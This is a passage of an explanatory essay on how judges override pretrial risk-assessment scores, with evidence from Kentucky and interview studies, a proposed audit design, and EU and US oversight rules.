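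The strongest evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk points. Judges could see without the tool that these people were low-risk, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation must have given judges something other than information about risk. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less harm to a judge who followed official advice. Albright told McKay that after the new law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The data fit this explanation but don't measure blame directly, and some judges may have felt they should do what the legislature asked.

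Judges still required money bail from more than half of the people covered by the recommendation. Releasing every low- and moderate-risk defendant, as the recommendation implied, would have raised their release rate by 37 points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67% (American Constitution Society, 2018). This change is smaller than the one Albright found, probably because many defendants were already paying bail and going home before the recommendation.

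This many overrides do not necessarily mean that judges were careless. The legislature wanted judges to be more lenient than they had been. Its recommendation covered scores below 14, whereas Albright calculates that one matching judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. A cap on overrides of, say, 15% would have forced judges to change a large share of their decisions, however good they were at spotting exceptions.

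The recommendation also opened a racial gap. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright reports that before the law took effect, judges treated Black and white defendants with low and moderate scores about equally. Afterwards, release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants as a whole would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

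Most of this gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating the two groups differently. Suppose one judge sees 95 white and five Black defendants and follows lenient advice 60% of the time, regardless of race. Another sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants and follows it 40% of the time, also regardless of race. Together they follow it for 81 of 155 white defendants (52%) but only 19 of 45 Black defendants (42%). In Kentucky, judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, possibly because it protected them less from political criticism in racially mixed places. Checking each judge separately would miss this pattern.

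### When a stated reason hides a bad override

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for each override, but they could meet this requirement by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". That phrase only restates the judge's conclusion. A useful reason is a fact that someone can check, such as that the defendant has a one-way ticket for the day before his trial.

Even a true and specific reason may not be why the judge made the decision. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American cities or counties in 2022 and 2023, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Most of those hearings began with a brief mention of the risk assessment. Judges cited the score when it suited their decision, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral comment on the case.

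One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, described setting aside a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. She also detained a man with a low score who was carrying a gun with an extended magazine. Either decision might have been right, since tools can give old convictions too much weight and hers didn't account for weapons. But a judge who cites the score only when it supports her may be using it to add authority to a decision she would have made anyway.

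These judges told Esthappan that they feared news stories about people they had released, while nobody held them to account for detaining people with low scores. A judge called Hall also said he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. These are the judges' own accounts, so they show how judges use scores to explain decisions, but not whether the decisions turned out badly.

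A judge can also give a reason that is accurate and checkable but apply it inconsistently. She might detain one man because he has no fixed address and release another who also has none. The reasons for each decision could look sensible on their own, so a reviewer would have to compare many cases to notice the inconsistency.

### Whether human oversight corrects a tool

Legislatures and courts often answer criticism of a tool by saying that a human makes the final decision. Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight often legitimizes tools without correcting them. The Wisconsin ruling in *Loomis* may be an example. The court accepted several serious criticisms of COMPAS but, partly because it expected judges to exercise discretion, let them keep using the tool.

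Kentucky's experience also suggests a danger that nobody will accept responsibility for a mistake, such as wrongly detaining a defendant. Officials can blame the judge because she could have overridden the tool, while the judge can say that she followed official advice.

Green's argument suggests that a court should not offer overrides as the remedy for a tool's faults unless it has evidence that they correct those faults. Oversight can still correct a score, as when a judge notices that a conviction appears twice in the record and has an officer run the score again.

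### A workable audit

A court could collect that evidence in five steps:

1. Before each decision, an officer records the score, the recommendation and a standard set of facts that the tool leaves out.
2. The judge records the decision and, if she overrides the tool, the ground and the fact that supports it.
3. The court records what happens next, separating missed court dates, minor arrests and arrests for violence.
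4. An auditor compares overridden cases with others that had the same score and similar facts.
5. The auditor sends the results to the judges.

The officer must record the extra facts for every defendant. If the court records a lack of fixed address only when it leads to an override, the auditor can't find the defendants with no fixed address whose scores judges followed. Recording the facts before the judge decides also makes it harder for her to look for a reason afterward.

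Selective labels make harsh overrides hard to check. But if the court assigns cases to judges at random, the auditor can compare strict and lenient judges, as the bail studies did. For example, if 200 defendants have a low score and no fixed address, and half of them go to stricter judges, the auditor can compare the outcomes of the two halves.

| | Stricter judges | More lenient judges |
|---|---|---|
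| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Detained | 60 | 10 |
| Released | 40 | 90 |
| Missed court or were arrested after release | 6 | 14 |

If the lenient judges had released all 100 of their defendants, between 14 and 24 would have missed court or been arrested, depending on what the ten detained people would have done. Chance differences aside, the same range applies to the stricter judges' 100 defendants. Six of those cases occurred among the 40 people they released, so between eight and 18 of the 60 they detained, or 13% to 30%, would have missed court or been arrested. If the rate for other people with the same score is 12%, having no fixed address could be anything from a weak reason to detain someone to a fairly strong one. The range would be narrower if the lenient judges had detained fewer people.

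The auditor also has to allow for the effects of supervision. At sentencing, the judge should note whether she departed from the recommendation because of risk or because of blame.

Judges may react to a tool differently depending on how a court tests it. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) simulate three possible effects using data from the randomized trial of the PSA. A judge may follow a tool more if she sees its scores in most of her cases, less if it rates many people as high-risk, and less if she sees it make mistakes. The simulations do not show that judges behave this way. Raji and Liu also point out that the trial's one judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, and so may have ignored it to treat all cases alike. A court testing a new override rule should therefore assign it to some judges and not others, instead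 of alternating between cases.

Feedback should cover the judge's mistakes as well as the tool's. The auditor can tell her what happened when her colleagues released people similar to those she detained. If a ground for overrides predicts misconduct, developers can add it to the tool, and judges will no longer need to override for that reason.

### Judges with good records and judicial independence

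Some bail judges seem to predict better than others, so a court could give those judges more freedom to override. But it would have trouble identifying them. The mid-Atlantic study covered about 610 cases per judge, and the average judge released about 53 people against the tool's advice. If 20% of those 53 committed misconduct, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a good judge from a fairly poor one. A judge's results across all her cases would be more reliable, but only where the court assigns cases at random.

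Ranking judges also conflicts with judicial independence, the principle that judges should decide cases without expecting officials to punish or reward them for the result. If an administrator can reduce a judge's powers because people she released were arrested, the judge has a reason to consider her ranking when deciding whether to jail someone. An opponent could use a published ranking against her in an election. A defendant who is a genuine exception could lose his chance of release because his case happened to go to a low-ranked judge. The objection is stronger at sentencing, where there is no agreed measure of a good decision.

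Judges can, however, learn how their predictions turned out and remain independent. Appeal courts already correct judges' decisions, and a judge who sees her results privately is still free to decide the next case as she thinks right. A court could therefore use individual judges' records only for feedback and training, publish results for the court as a whole, and apply the same override rule to every judge.

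### Sending unusual cases to a fuller hearing

Judges and lawyers in the courts Esthappan studied most often described pretrial hearings as lasting five minutes, which is rarely long enough to examine an unusual claim. A court could decide most cases quickly and send a few to a longer hearing, with a lawyer for the defendant and time to check documents. Good reasons to do so include:

- One side offers evidence of a rare and decisive fact.
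- The parties dispute an entry that would change the risk band.
- The developers had few past cases with a similar combination of facts.
- Two equally good tools give different recommendations.

A risk close to 50% is not in itself a good reason for overriding a score. The tool may have a reliable rate from thousands of similar people, and a longer hearing might reveal nothing that separates those who reoffend from those who don't. A low score can be much less reliable. For example, few people are first arrested at 70 for a serious assault, so a tool's estimate for such a man depends mostly on how it combines facts about people less like him.

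Longer hearings take time from other cases unless the court adds hearing time. A court that gives each of 100 cases five minutes needs 500 minutes. If it gives ten of them half an hour instead, it needs 750 minutes, or it must cut the other 90 to just over two minutes each. A defendant may also have to wait in jail for the longer hearing, so the court should hold it within a day or two and release him in the meantime if it safely can.

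The referral should state the question the hearing must answer, which Pennsylvania's requests for more information did not do. A court could also send a small random sample of ordinary cases to the longer hearing. If judges predict no better in those cases than in five-minute hearings, extra time alone is not improving their predictions.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes many systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending as "high-risk". Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

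These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the change. The Act gives people the power to disregard a score but does not specify when a judge should use that power or how a court would learn whether she uses it well. It is also debatable whether a simple points table meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

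The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) offers American agencies voluntary guidance from a task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. The guidance covers automated systems whose predictions or recommendations influence decisions, which seems to include software that calculates a PSA score. It classifies any system that influences bail, sentencing or parole as "substantial-risk".

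For such systems, the framework recommends that people have clear authority to override the output, and enough time, information and training to do so. The agency should record every override with the reason for it, make the records available for appeals, and regularly publish how often overrides happen and why. Independent experts should test the system, and the agency should reassess it every year. The framework would also prohibit a system that makes decisions about liberty if people can't substantially review them, unless the agency can fix the problem. Louisiana's parole rule would probably not meet that standard, since the board can't release a prisoner whose score is too high.

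The framework's main steps do not define a good reason for an override or an acceptable rate of overrides. They call for agencies to track errors, but not specifically to compare the outcomes of overridden cases with those of similar cases. An agency could therefore publish every reason its judges gave without learning whether any of those reasons predicted reoffending. The task force also lists unsettled questions, including what expertise an agency needs before it adopts AI, how small agencies can get independent help, and what outside oversight courts or legislatures should provide. Its later case studies, which the Council on Criminal Justice describes as hypothetical, cover policing, public defence and corrections, but not a judge's use of a risk score.

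It is also unclear who would put the framework into practice. Stanford Law School (2026) compared possible institutions on criteria including how easily each could start work and whether it would have the right expertise. The researchers had leaned towards a federal body, but they now think that federal, state and local bodies working together may be most feasible in current politics.
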